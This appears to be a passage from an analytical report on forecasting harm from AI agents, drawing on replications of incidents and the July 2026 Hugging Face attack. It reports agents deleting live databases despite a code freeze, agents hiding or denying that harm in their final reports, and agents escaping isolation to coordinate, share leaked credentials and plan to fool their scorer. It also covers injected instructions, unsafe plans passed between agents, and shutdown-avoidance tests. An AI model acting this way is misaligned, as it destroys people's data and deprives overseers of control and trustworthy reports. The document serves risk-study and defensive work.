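Replit's main fix was to limit the agent's access by separating development databases from live ones. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion on 20 July and promised to make the separation automatic, TechTarget reports. Soon afterwards, heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* described the separation as being in beta, with a release to all users due within weeks. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app gets its own live database. The company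 also added a planning mode, in which the agent can't change code or data, and gave the agent Replit's internal documentation so that it would describe recovery options correctly. SaaStr still complained that nobody could enforce a code freeze.

### The same task with and without the shared database

One incident can't show how much each cause contributed, because nobody saw what the agent would have done with separate databases. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) built versions with and without that separation. Their system, ROGUE-AI, treats an incident report as a claim that some feature of the environment, the hazard, made the harm more likely. It rebuilds the incident offline, along with a matched control that lacks only the hazard.

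In the Replit rebuild, the agent's instructions declare a code freeze, and a user reports that a demo app's search for executives is broken. According to the project's introductory file, previews, tests and the live site share one database. The test setup deletes and recreates the table of executives, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes all 1,206 rows. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database. A script checks the data afterwards for harm, because agents often misreport what they did.

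Wang and colleagues ran five current models: GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents deleted the live rows in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs.

The quantity that the comparison estimates is

effect of the hazard = chance of harm with the hazard − chance of harm without it,

for the same model, task and instructions. An agent that runs the tests takes the same step in both versions, but the step destroys live data in only one. The control therefore sets the number of opportunities to zero and leaves the agent as it was, which is what Replit did for its customers when it separated the databases.

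As in the Tencent experiment, the design guaranteed the zero in the control, because the researchers accepted a control only if even an agent ordered to act recklessly did no harm in it. The informative result is the rate of one half, which shows that ordinary agents fixing an ordinary bug will often destroy live data if they can reach it.

That half is an average over models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 66 runs, GPT-5.6-sol wiped nothing in three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped data in one of three. Most of the deletions must therefore have come from Gemini and DeepSeek. A company that ran GPT-5.6-luna could have shared its databases and seen no incident for a long time. But 66 runs without a deletion are weak evidence of safety, because an agent with a propensity of 1 in 100 would produce the same record about half the time. At 200 opportunities a month, that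 agent would cause two incidents a month on average.

The rebuild may also differ from what happened at SaaStr. The company attributes the deletion to destructive commands run after empty queries and doesn't mention a test suite. Lemkin later found that Replit could not guarantee it would run a unit test, an automated check of a small piece of code, without deleting a database. That makes the rebuilt mechanism plausible, though only Replit's logs could confirm it.

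### What the other replications add

ROGUE-AI used language-model agents to search the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and they found 253. Another agent compared each report with the most detailed source it could open. It corrected 76 records and found two that their sources contradicted. One of the two blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error. The researchers built 108 replications, covering 96 of the 199 incidents that qualified.

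They report that they reproduced the harm in 96 of the 108 replications (89%), meaning that at least one model did harm at least once. The five current models account for 57 of these. Older or weaker models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, did the harm in another 23 where the current models had not. The last 16 reproduced only after the researchers had adjusted the rebuild, for example by allowing more turns or adding a product detail that the report had left out. The 89% is good evidence that most published reports describe something that can happen, but it doesn't measure how often models fail.

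The rates per run are closer to a propensity. Depending on the model, agents did harm in 18% to 33% of the runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of the control runs. GPT-5.6-luna, for instance, did harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and in one of 549 control runs. In the rebuild of a September 2026 case where an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals, agents used the browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs with the hazard and in none of the 30 control runs.

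The 18% to 33% range is a poor estimate of the propensity of a company's own agents, because the researchers chose incidents that had already gone wrong once and placed each hazard on the natural path through the task. Commercial products may also behave better than the researchers' simple test software. Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code on ten of the replications that involved destructive actions. Nine of the ten produced no harm in 54 runs, and in the Replit case both products stopped to ask permission because of the freeze.

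The tenth produced harm every time. Apple's iCloud can move a file to the cloud and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. The agents copied the placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals, which destroyed the user's documents. A placeholder can carry the right checksum, the number that programs use to verify a copy, so an agent that checked its work would find nothing wrong.

Across all 108 replications, differences between the replications account for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between the five models account for 2%. For these models, knowing what an agent can reach and what it has to do would help a forecaster more than knowing which model it runs. That might not hold for a wider range of models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which the researchers tested later, did harm in 12% of runs on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the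 other five.

Wang and colleagues also changed the agents' behaviour without changing their access. For each model, they took the 7 to 11 replications it failed most reliably, in which it did harm in 85% to 98% of runs. After every tool output they added a note naming the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would delete the live database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did harm in one run of 40, but other models still did harm in up to 62% of runs. With a note of the same length about something else, harm occurred in 83% to 98% of runs. How much a warning helps depends on the model, whereas deleting a credential works for any model.

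Restrictions have to remove the access itself, though. Allow-lists, narrower credentials, spending caps and similar checks outside the model limited harm to 26 of 730 runs. When the researchers varied the scenario so that the same action took a different form, harm rose to 98 of 352 runs. One check blocked the web addresses that a site's owner had listed as off limits, but an agent fetched the same data from an unlisted address.

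### Harm without an attacker

Of the 199 qualifying incidents, 72 caused harm in the real world, and 62 of those had no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. The most common causes were an action on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or folder (23), and a high-impact action with no confirmation step or limit to stop it (21). By contrast, 88 of the 89 demonstrations by security researchers in the collection involved an attacker, and 76 used injected instructions.

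The 62 may overstate the true share because a company notices a missing database within hours but may never learn that an agent leaked its files to an outsider. Even so, a forecast that counts only hostile messages as opportunities would leave out most of the known harm. It also has to count ordinary steps that an agent takes near live systems.

Claude Code deleted DataTalks.Club's student database with no attacker involved. In another case, news reports tied an outage at Amazon's cloud business to its coding agent Kiro, which had reportedly deleted and recreated an environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than the agent.

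ROGUE-AI can't settle that dispute. No model repeated the Kiro deletion in the version built for cloud operations, or the DataTalks.Club deletion in the equivalent version. Reports of such cases usually give the harmful command but little of the session that led up to it, so the researchers had to guess the context. The results also depend on which model builds the replication. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals, the overall harm rate was about the same (11 of 30 runs compared with 11 of 33), but the two versions agreed in only six of the 11 cases on whether the incident repeated.

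### How common this access is

To apply these results, a forecaster needs to know how many agents can reach live systems. Three surveys from 2026 give a rough idea, though each is connected to a company that sells a remedy.

The password company 1Password had a research firm survey 1,000 employees, half of them developers and half in IT or security, at US companies with at least 250 staff. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports that 71% of respondents said agents have access to sensitive data such as customer information. Forty percent of developers said they give agents access and don't revoke it when the task ends. Passwords are often stored where an agent could find them. Thirty percent of respondents keep secrets in an environment file, the kind of settings file that held the shop's live password, and 25% write them directly into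 code, scripts or configuration files.

Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The article doesn't name the sponsor, but its only interviewee is a vice president of Illumio, which sells software that limits how far intruders can move through a network. Seventy percent of respondents now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live environment with nobody checking its work.

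The third survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reached 228 IT and security professionals in January. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, funded it and helped write the questions. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 85% of organisations use agents in production and that 74% of respondents say agents often receive more access than they need. At 31% of the organisations, agents run under a human user's identity, which gives them access to whatever that person can reach. Agents work with cloud infrastructure at 44% of organisations and with development pipelines at 35%, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, which draws on the same survey.

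All three sponsors benefit from alarming answers, and a question about whether agents "often" get too much access invites agreement. The larger problem for a forecast is the unit being counted. The Cloud Security Alliance found agents in production at 85% of organisations, and 46% of the developers in 1Password's survey run them there, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, but neither figure is a share of agent runs. A company where one agent in fifty has a live password counts the same as one where all of them do.

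The surveys also don't give a growth rate. Only Illumio's covers change over time, and it counts the organisations that have loosened their approval rules without measuring by how much. The surveys are most useful as a warning against assuming that an agent's access is narrow because nobody remembers widening it. An operator can get its own figure instead by listing the credentials each of its agents can reach.

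### Access that outlasts its use

The 40% of developers who leave access in place after a task create exposure that a list of current tasks wouldn't show. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, call this privilege creep. They propose measuring it by counting the permissions the agent could use but doesn't need at each step of a task, then adding up the counts.

Suppose the shop's agent has to read a file, then change a setting, then send a message. If it holds all three permissions throughout, it has two at each step that it doesn't need, for a total of six units. If it gets each permission at first use and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires when its step ends, the total is zero.

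Three of the six units come from permissions that the agent received too early, such as the right to send messages while it was still reading. The other three come from permissions it still held after it had finished using them, and granting permissions later does not reduce these. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when they replayed 12 invented workflows of four to seven steps.

| When the agent holds a permission | Unneeded units per workflow | Units left over after last use | Permissions still open at the end |
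|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in its field, throughout | 117.3 | 13 | 22.3 |
| Everything the task needs, throughout | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| From first use onwards | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Only during the step that needs it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An operator who moved from the first row to the third would cut the total by almost 90% but leave the third column unchanged.

The leftover units also grow faster than the task. If each of T steps needs a new permission and none expires, the agent accumulates 0 + 1 + ... + (T − 1) = T(T − 1)/2 units. A task of six steps leaves 15 units and a task of 12 steps leaves 66, more than four times as many. Real tasks reuse permissions, which the invented workflows never do. Once an agent has all the permissions it will need, the leftover units grow only in proportion to task length. Forecasts that scale exposure in proportion to task length could therefore be too low for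 varied tasks in which the agent keeps connecting to new systems.

These units aren't opportunities for serious harm, since many leftover permissions are harmless and an agent needs some reason to use a dangerous one. Yu and colleagues supplied such a reason in a small test with Qwen2 7B, an old and small model. The model had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After it sent the reply, it received a fake delivery receipt containing a request to send a second message to an outsider. The model tried to send that message in all 12 runs that included the receipt. It succeeded in all nine where it still had permission to send and in none of the three where the permission had expired.

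In the competing-hazards model, the chance of trying, *a*, was the same in every run, and the chance that the environment let the attempt through, *b*, was either one or zero. This separates access from behaviour even more cleanly than the Replit rebuild, but the test used only one workflow and one model, with three repetitions per condition that gave identical results within each condition. The researchers also knew in advance what each step required, so they could make permissions expire at the right moment, whereas an operator would have to infer those requirements. Yu and colleagues present their results as showing what can happen and make no claim about how often it does.

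### Incident counts as a check on a forecast

If exposure grows as forecast, the number of incidents should eventually rise too. Wang and colleagues recorded when each of the 199 qualifying incidents was first reported, which allows a rough check. The last column of the table scales the ten months of 2026 to a full year.

| | 2025 | January to October 2026 | Growth at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
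| No attacker | 13 | 77 | 7.1-fold |
| Attacker | 50 | 59 | 1.4-fold |
| All | 63 | 136 | 2.6-fold |

If incidents without an attacker really grew sevenfold, exposure may have grown about sevenfold while propensity stayed the same. But thirteen incidents in a year is a small count, consistent with an underlying rate of about 7 to 22, so the growth could be anywhere from fourfold to thirteenfold before considering other sources of error.

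A catalogue also records only the incidents that somebody publishes and its compilers find:

catalogued incidents = exposure × propensity × share published × share found.

A rise in any of the four raises the count. If the published share doubled between the two years, correcting for that would shrink the sevenfold rise to 3.5-fold. The incidents with an attacker offer a partial control, because the same searches found them. Their count rose only 1.4-fold, so better searching in general probably doesn't explain the sevenfold rise. But most of them are demonstrations, and security researchers choose when to stage those. Journalists may also have become more interested in agents that fail without an attacker's help.

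Part of the rise may come from AI companies disclosing more incidents, which would increase the count even if agents misbehaved no more often. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker over the two years, 62 did harm in the real world, and nearly all the rest came from the companies' own evaluations. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, for example, became public because the companies involved chose to release their findings.

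The share of records involving real harm in *The Agent Incident Registry* depends heavily on its sources. Its compilers, who work for a company that sells agent-security products, gathered 487 records from 17 kinds of source. Real harm occurred in 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. The figure is 31% without the single website that contributed most of those records, and 40% without the ten largest. It rises because the excluded sites mainly published demonstrations, which rarely caused real harm, and not because the agents in the remaining records are more dangerous.

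The same mixture can make autonomy look more dangerous than the evidence supports. Among those 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of the records for assistants and 54% of those for fully autonomous systems. But 57 of the 83 assistant records come from responsible disclosure, where a researcher reports a weakness to the vendor, and only one of those 57 involved real harm. When the compilers adjusted their full catalogue to give each level of autonomy the same mix of sources, the shares became 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

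Incident counts can also differ between catalogues that cover overlapping periods. The registry has 38 records in which a generative AI system did something unsafe without any attacker, while ROGUE-AI has 90. Their definitions differ, and the registry runs from 2022 to 5 September 2026, while ROGUE-AI starts in January 2025 and ends almost two months after the registry. A forecaster who started from the registry's count would expect less than half as many incidents as one who started from ROGUE-AI's.

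Incident catalogues can miss cases because agents don't always report the harm they cause. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash's closing message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. An operator who relies on these messages would miss many incidents, so a company's count can rise simply because it has started to inspect its systems after each run.

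Replications can narrow down the reasons for a rise in incidents because they hold access constant. If newer models did harm more often in the same rebuilt incidents, a higher propensity for harm would be a likely cause. But so far, current models have got safely through 23 replications that older or weaker ones failed, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than the models before it. Growing exposure and disclosure therefore more likely explain the rise since 2025, although rebuilt incidents test only mistakes that agents have already made.

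## Many agents at once: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Most of the calculations so far treat runs as independent. That assumption is weaker when a company runs hundreds of agents on similar work, because agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, and one agent may pass a harmful plan to others. Both happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

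Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They caught it making errors, so their counts are approximate.

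### From one message to 700 agents

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent had to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. The instructions ruled out every other method. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the target program can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability.

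From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. OpenAI intends its agents to be isolated from one another in most training and evaluation, but these agents found a way to leave each other messages. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

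The agents were mostly looking for information about how ExploitGym scored them, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. On 11 July one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and another posted a working copy of the method. The share of agents on the message board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents took part in total.

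The share of agents that joined depends on which agents we count in the total. METR does not give the exact number launched, so the first row assumes 30,000.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched (assumed) | 30,000 | 2.3% |
| Agents that used the board by 13 July | about 1,200 | 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | over 90% |

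An agent that never saw the board had little chance to join, so the first row mostly reflects how few agents had the opportunity. The last row comes closest to measuring agents' propensity to join. But those agents were a selected group, because they had already spent hours on an unauthorised board, and an agent more inclined to follow its instructions might have left. METR found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

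### The chance that at least one agent escapes

The competing-hazards model gives the chance that a single run ends in escape within its attempt budget. Call that chance F. For N independent runs, the same multiplication as for independent opportunities gives

chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − F)<sup>N</sup>.

With an invented F of 0.001 and 1,200 agents, the chance is 70%, the same as for the invented company in a month with 1,200 opportunities. Lowering it to 1% with as many agents would require an F of about 1 in 120,000.

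Bouke warns against treating N agents with K attempts each as one agent with N × K attempts. In the impossible task from the earlier table, an agent has a 0.1% chance of escaping and a 1.9% chance of stopping at each attempt. A single agent allowed 1,000 attempts escapes in 5% of runs. With ten independent agents allowed 100 attempts each, the chance that at least one escapes is 36%. The risk is higher with ten agents because the others can continue when one stops.

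Agents that share their findings can also get around a limit on each agent's attempts. In the ExploitGym runs, the agent that started the main board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and the second agent continued the search from there.

### Why escapes are not independent

Agents can fail together even if they never communicate. Suppose a company gives all 1,200 agents the same task, and there is a 10% chance that the task is impossible. Each agent has a 1% chance of escaping if the task is impossible, and no chance otherwise. F is still 0.001 on average, and the expected number of escapes is still 1.2. But the chance that at least one agent escapes is only about 10%, and when the task is impossible, about 12 agents escape. An operator could run nine batches without an incident and then have about 12 escapes in the tenth.

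About 95% of the ExploitGym agents in the attack ran the same internal research model. Two agents separately had the idea of a message board. One started a board about five hours before the other, unaware of it, founded the main one. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives a likely reason, which is that agents had occasionally learned during training to improvise channels for working together, and the training process had reinforced this.

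Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything. But their written reasoning shows that they shared an assumption, drawn from the published paper on ExploitGym, that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the check they expected, and the attack grew out of that work.

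When the runs may depend on one another in any way, Bouke gives the limits

F ≤ chance of at least one escape ≤ the smaller of 1 and N × F.

The lower limit applies if all the agents escape together or not at all, and the upper limit applies if escapes never overlap, so that their chances add up. With F at 0.001 and 1,200 agents, the limits are 0.1% and 100%, a range too wide to be much use for forecasting. With 100 agents, the limits are 0.1% and 10%, and assuming independence gives 9.5%. For small groups, the independent formula is therefore close to the worst case for the chance of any escape, but it can still badly understate how many agents escape at once.

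These limits hold only if F is the chance for an agent working under the same conditions as the group. Messages between agents can change F, so if a developer measures F by testing agents one at a time and then connects them, the true chance could lie above the calculated upper limit.

### Why unsolved tasks mattered so much

The clearest sign of a shared cause is which tasks the agents discussed. Bouke's estimate, mentioned earlier, is that out-of-scope coordination was about 47 times as frequent on never-solved tasks as on solved ones. It rests on three figures from OpenAI: 198 never-solved tasks, 700 solved ones, and a 93% share for the never-solved tasks among those discussed on the board. Let D be the number of tasks discussed. Then

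- the share of never-solved tasks that agents discussed is 0.93D / 198
- the share of solved tasks that agents discussed is 0.07D / 700.

Dividing the first by the second cancels D and leaves (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700), which is about 47. OpenAI rounded the 93%, so the ratio could be from about 44 to 51.

Only 198 tasks were never solved, so even if agents discussed all of them, D was also at most 213, and at most 15 of the 700 solved tasks came up.

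The ratio counts each task once, however many times it came up. It also doesn't measure how many agents joined the attack, because an agent with a solvable task could join once it had found the board. Still, it gives an operator a practical reason to look for impossible tasks before launching a large batch. An agent that meets one alone may give up or escape, but in a large group it may also start a channel that hundreds of others then use.

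### The epidemic account

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from epidemiology to describe how misbehaviour spreads from one agent to many. The model separates how often unsafe behaviour starts without outside influence, how often a misbehaving agent communicates with others, how often a recipient adopts the behaviour, and how quickly an affected agent recovers or someone stops it. Wu and colleagues work at Tencent, as do the researchers behind *The Missing Boundary*.

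Let d be the average number of agents that a misbehaving agent reaches before it stops, and q the chance that each of them adopts the behaviour. Then the average number of agents that it converts is

R<sub>0</sub> = d × q.

R<sub>0</sub> is the reproduction number that epidemiologists use for diseases. If it is below 1, each outbreak eventually dies out, affecting an average of 1 / (1 − R<sub>0</sub>) agents, including the first.

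Suppose each misbehaving agent reaches four others and a fifth of them adopt its plan. R<sub>0</sub> is then 0.8, and an average outbreak affects five agents. If 1,200 agents produce 1.2 starts on average, about six agents end up misbehaving. If the operator halves the number of contacts, R<sub>0</sub> falls to 0.4 and the expected total drops to two. If the operator raises contacts from four to five, R<sub>0</sub> reaches 1 and the expected total in the model is no longer finite, though in practice the number of agents and the length of their runs would limit the outbreak. A small increase in communication can therefore raise the expected number of misbehaving agents far more than a similar increase in the number of agents.

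Contagion changes how many agents become involved, but not the 70% chance that some agent misbehaves, because one agent must misbehave before the behavior can spread. The attack on Hugging Face was one incident involving about 700 agents, and a forecast that only counts incidents would give it the same weight as one agent deleting one database.

A message board makes d very large because every reader counts as a contact. With hundreds of agents reading and most of them joining, R<sub>0</sub> would have been far above 1. The attack then shrank mainly because a large group of agents stopped running at once early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Wu and colleagues do not try to reconstruct the incident, and the agents involved may have joined for reasons the model leaves out.

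### Handing an unsafe plan to another agent

Wu and colleagues tested the adoption step. They wrote 20 scenarios, covering work such as releasing software, handling medical data and issuing refunds. Each agent had access to one tool that did something forbidden and one that resolved the problem safely. The researchers tested each model in three ways:

- They gave it a legitimate task.
- They asked it directly to do the forbidden thing.
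- They gave it the record of an unfinished run in which another model had inspected the situation and was about to use the forbidden tool. The only new instruction was "Continue".

A Qwen model with weakened safety training produced the unfinished runs. The researchers counted harm only when the recipient itself carried out the forbidden action.

| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request | Unfinished unsafe run |
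|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM 5.3 refused or failed to carry out most direct requests for harmful actions, but it completed more than half of the harmful actions when it was given them as work already in progress. A company that tests its agents only with direct harmful requests may therefore overestimate how well they resist harmful influence from each other.

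The rates are rough because each comes from 20 runs, and Qwen's last two columns differ by a single scenario. The zeros don't show that agents rarely start unsafe behaviour, because zero in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The unfinished run also appeared in the recipient's own history, where it probably influenced the recipient more than a message from an unknown agent would have. No agent passed the behaviour on to a third, so the experiment can't be used to estimate R<sub>0</sub>.

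A follow-up test suggests that a ready-made action influences a recipient much more than a partial explanation does. The researchers cut the unfinished runs short, at roughly a quarter, half or three quarters of their length. DeepSeek then did no harm in 60 runs, but it never resolved the problem safely either, timing out in 22 runs and leaving the problem unresolved in the other 38. GLM 5.3 Flash did harm in six of 60 runs, and in all six the record still ended with a complete tool call. It may therefore be safer for one agent to hand another a summary of findings than a command waiting to run.

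### How permissions combine

Suppose the online shop adds a second agent. One agent answers customers' emails and has no access to the order database. The other maintains the database and never reads email. If an attacker emails a request to delete every order, the attack fails because the agent that reads the email can't delete orders.

Now suppose the shop lets the email agent send requests to the database agent. If the email agent passes on the requests in 1% of hostile emails and the database agent carries out 40% of those, then 4 in every 1,000 hostile emails lead to the orders being deleted. Neither agent has gained a tool or a password, so an auditor who checked each agent's permissions separately would still find that neither can both read email and delete orders.

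An agent with five permissions has ten possible pairs of them, so ten agents working separately have 100 pairs in total. If all ten can influence each other, there are 1,225 pairs. Most pairs are harmless, and the total isn't a count of opportunities for harm, but it shows why checking agents one by one misses more as a group grows. OpenAI similarly warns in its technical report that agents can combine credentials and permissions into attack paths that are hard to see when defenders assess each weakness separately.

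Agents can combine permissions in a more lasting way by sharing credentials. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. This one message widened the permissions of hundreds of agents, because any agent that could read the board could use the credentials. Shutting down the agent that posted them would not have removed the others' access. That required revoking the credentials, which Hugging Face did on 13 July.

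When one agent only asks another to act, the recipient can still refuse. Wu and colleagues recommend that before taking any action that changes something, the recipient check it against the original task and its current authorisation, even if the action is presented as work already under way. They have not tested how well this works.

### Counting opportunities in a pipeline

Many companies arrange agents in a pipeline, where each one passes its work to the next. Suppose one agent drafts a database change, a second edits it and a third applies it to the live database. Each job contains one opportunity for harm, even though three agents make decisions, because only the third can damage the live database. The other two affect the third's propensity to cause harm.

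Suppose each agent comes up with a harmful change in 1 job in 1,000 and adopts a harmful change from the agent before it half the time. The chance that the third agent applies a harmful change is then roughly

0.001 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.00175.

This is 1.75 times the risk from the third agent working alone. If agents adopted every harmful change they received, the risk would be three times that of a single agent, so counting three opportunities gives the worst case. If they never did, the two earlier agents would add no risk. Adding a fourth and fifth agent would raise the risk to just under twice that of a single agent, because more agents would have to adopt a harmful change made early in the pipeline for it to take effect.

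If all three agents hold the live password, there are three opportunities for harm, and the expected rate is about 4.25 harmful actions per 1,000 jobs, compared with 3 per 1,000 if the agents ignored each other. Most of the increase comes from giving the extra agents access.

The Hugging Face incident looks more like a case of multiplied opportunities. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the written reasons of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. Of these, 97 gave access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, while only 25 cited an assignment or dividing up the work, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. METR did not check the labels carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents already had a reason to attack from their own tasks, and the board gave them the means.

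In Tencent's experiment, by contrast, models almost never did harm on a legitimate task but often completed a harmful action that another model had prepared. Ordinary pipelines are probably closer to this case, because their agents usually have tasks they can finish and no reason of their own to break the rules. For these pipelines, a forecaster should count opportunities only for agents that hold dangerous permissions, and raise the estimated propensity of those agents to do harm to allow for what others pass to them. For a large group of agents that work on hard tasks and share a channel, a forecaster should count opportunities for every agent that can read the channel.

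Propensity may also be much lower outside a test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. It reports that their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If F fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one escape among 1,200 independent agents would drop from 70% to 1.2%. But that evaluation did not measure how readily agents would adopt a plan from another agent.

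## Predicting rare behaviour at larger scale: methods from Anthropic and OpenAI

An agent that does serious harm at 1 in 100,000 opportunities has a 97% chance of completing a test with 3,000 opportunities without an incident. If a company then gives it a million opportunities, it will cause ten incidents on average. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a way to predict rare failures from limited data, and both teams checked their predictions against a larger set of results.

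### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A model can answer the same query differently each time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour being studied. This is propensity measured for a single query. If testers ask each query only once, a query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 usually looks the same as one it always refuses. The method uses the difference between their elicitation probabilities.

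The forecast takes five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many responses or by reading off the probability the model assigns to a specified harmful output.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Riskier queries score higher. A p of 1 in 100,000 gives −2.44, and 1 in 1,000 gives −1.93.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, estimate the survival probability S, which is the share of all queries that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is about 1% for the tenth-highest score and 0.1% for the highest.
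4. Fit a straight line, ln S = a × score + b, to those ten points.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n to find the score that one query in n exceeds, and convert that score back to a probability.

Setting S to 1/n and rearranging gives

score exceeded by one query in n = −(ln n + b) / a.

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, which does not follow from its previous line.) The straight line is expected because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The largest values from many distributions behave like those of one of three families, and in one of these, the Gumbel family, ln S is nearly a straight line in the tail. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores plausibly belong to this family, but their main evidence is that the forecasts worked.

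Suppose the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 queries lie on a line, with a p of 1 in 100,000 for the tenth-highest and 1 in 1,000 for the highest. Then a is −4.51 and b is −15.62.

| Number of queries | Score that one query exceeds | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.42 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.91 | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.40 | 22% |

Someone who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no harmful responses. Based on the average elicitation probability in the test, about 1.7 harmful responses would be expected per million queries. Averaging along the extended line gives about nine per million. Nearly 90% of those nine would come from the riskiest 1 in 1,000 queries, and a test of 1,000 contains about one such query.

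### How accurate the extrapolation was

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 kinds of dangerous information. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

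The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores. If the 72% figure and this average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so errors of that size often made little practical difference.

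The line gave an underestimate in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal curve. An operator would prefer an overestimate, since an underestimate can make an unsafe system look safe.

A second experiment is closer to testing how agents behave. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer sought power, avoided shutdown or moved the model's own data to an outside location. On questions where no test prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the normal curve. The improvement is small, and a model's answers may not match its actions, as happened with Llama 3.1 in the simulated bank described earlier.

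Applying the method to agents would also take far more compute. A "query" would be the state of a run at some step, and each sample would be a continuation of that run, perhaps with dozens of tool calls. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how to reduce the number of samples needed for ordinary queries. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and weight each response by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. If the altered model responds harmfully 10% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to produce those responses, the estimated rate of harmful responses from the original is 0.01%.

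The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. It requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a closed model through an API can't apply it. The weights would also multiply at every step of a long run, which tends to make such estimates noisy.

Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a query could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one phrasing of a task is therefore a poor guide to other phrasings, so a forecast needs a broad sample of the phrasings users write.

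### Rare kinds of query that the test lacks

Extending the line works only if the riskiest queries in deployment are of the same kinds as the riskiest in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when they differ. They measured the probability that a model's response to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The extrapolation underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the estimate was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

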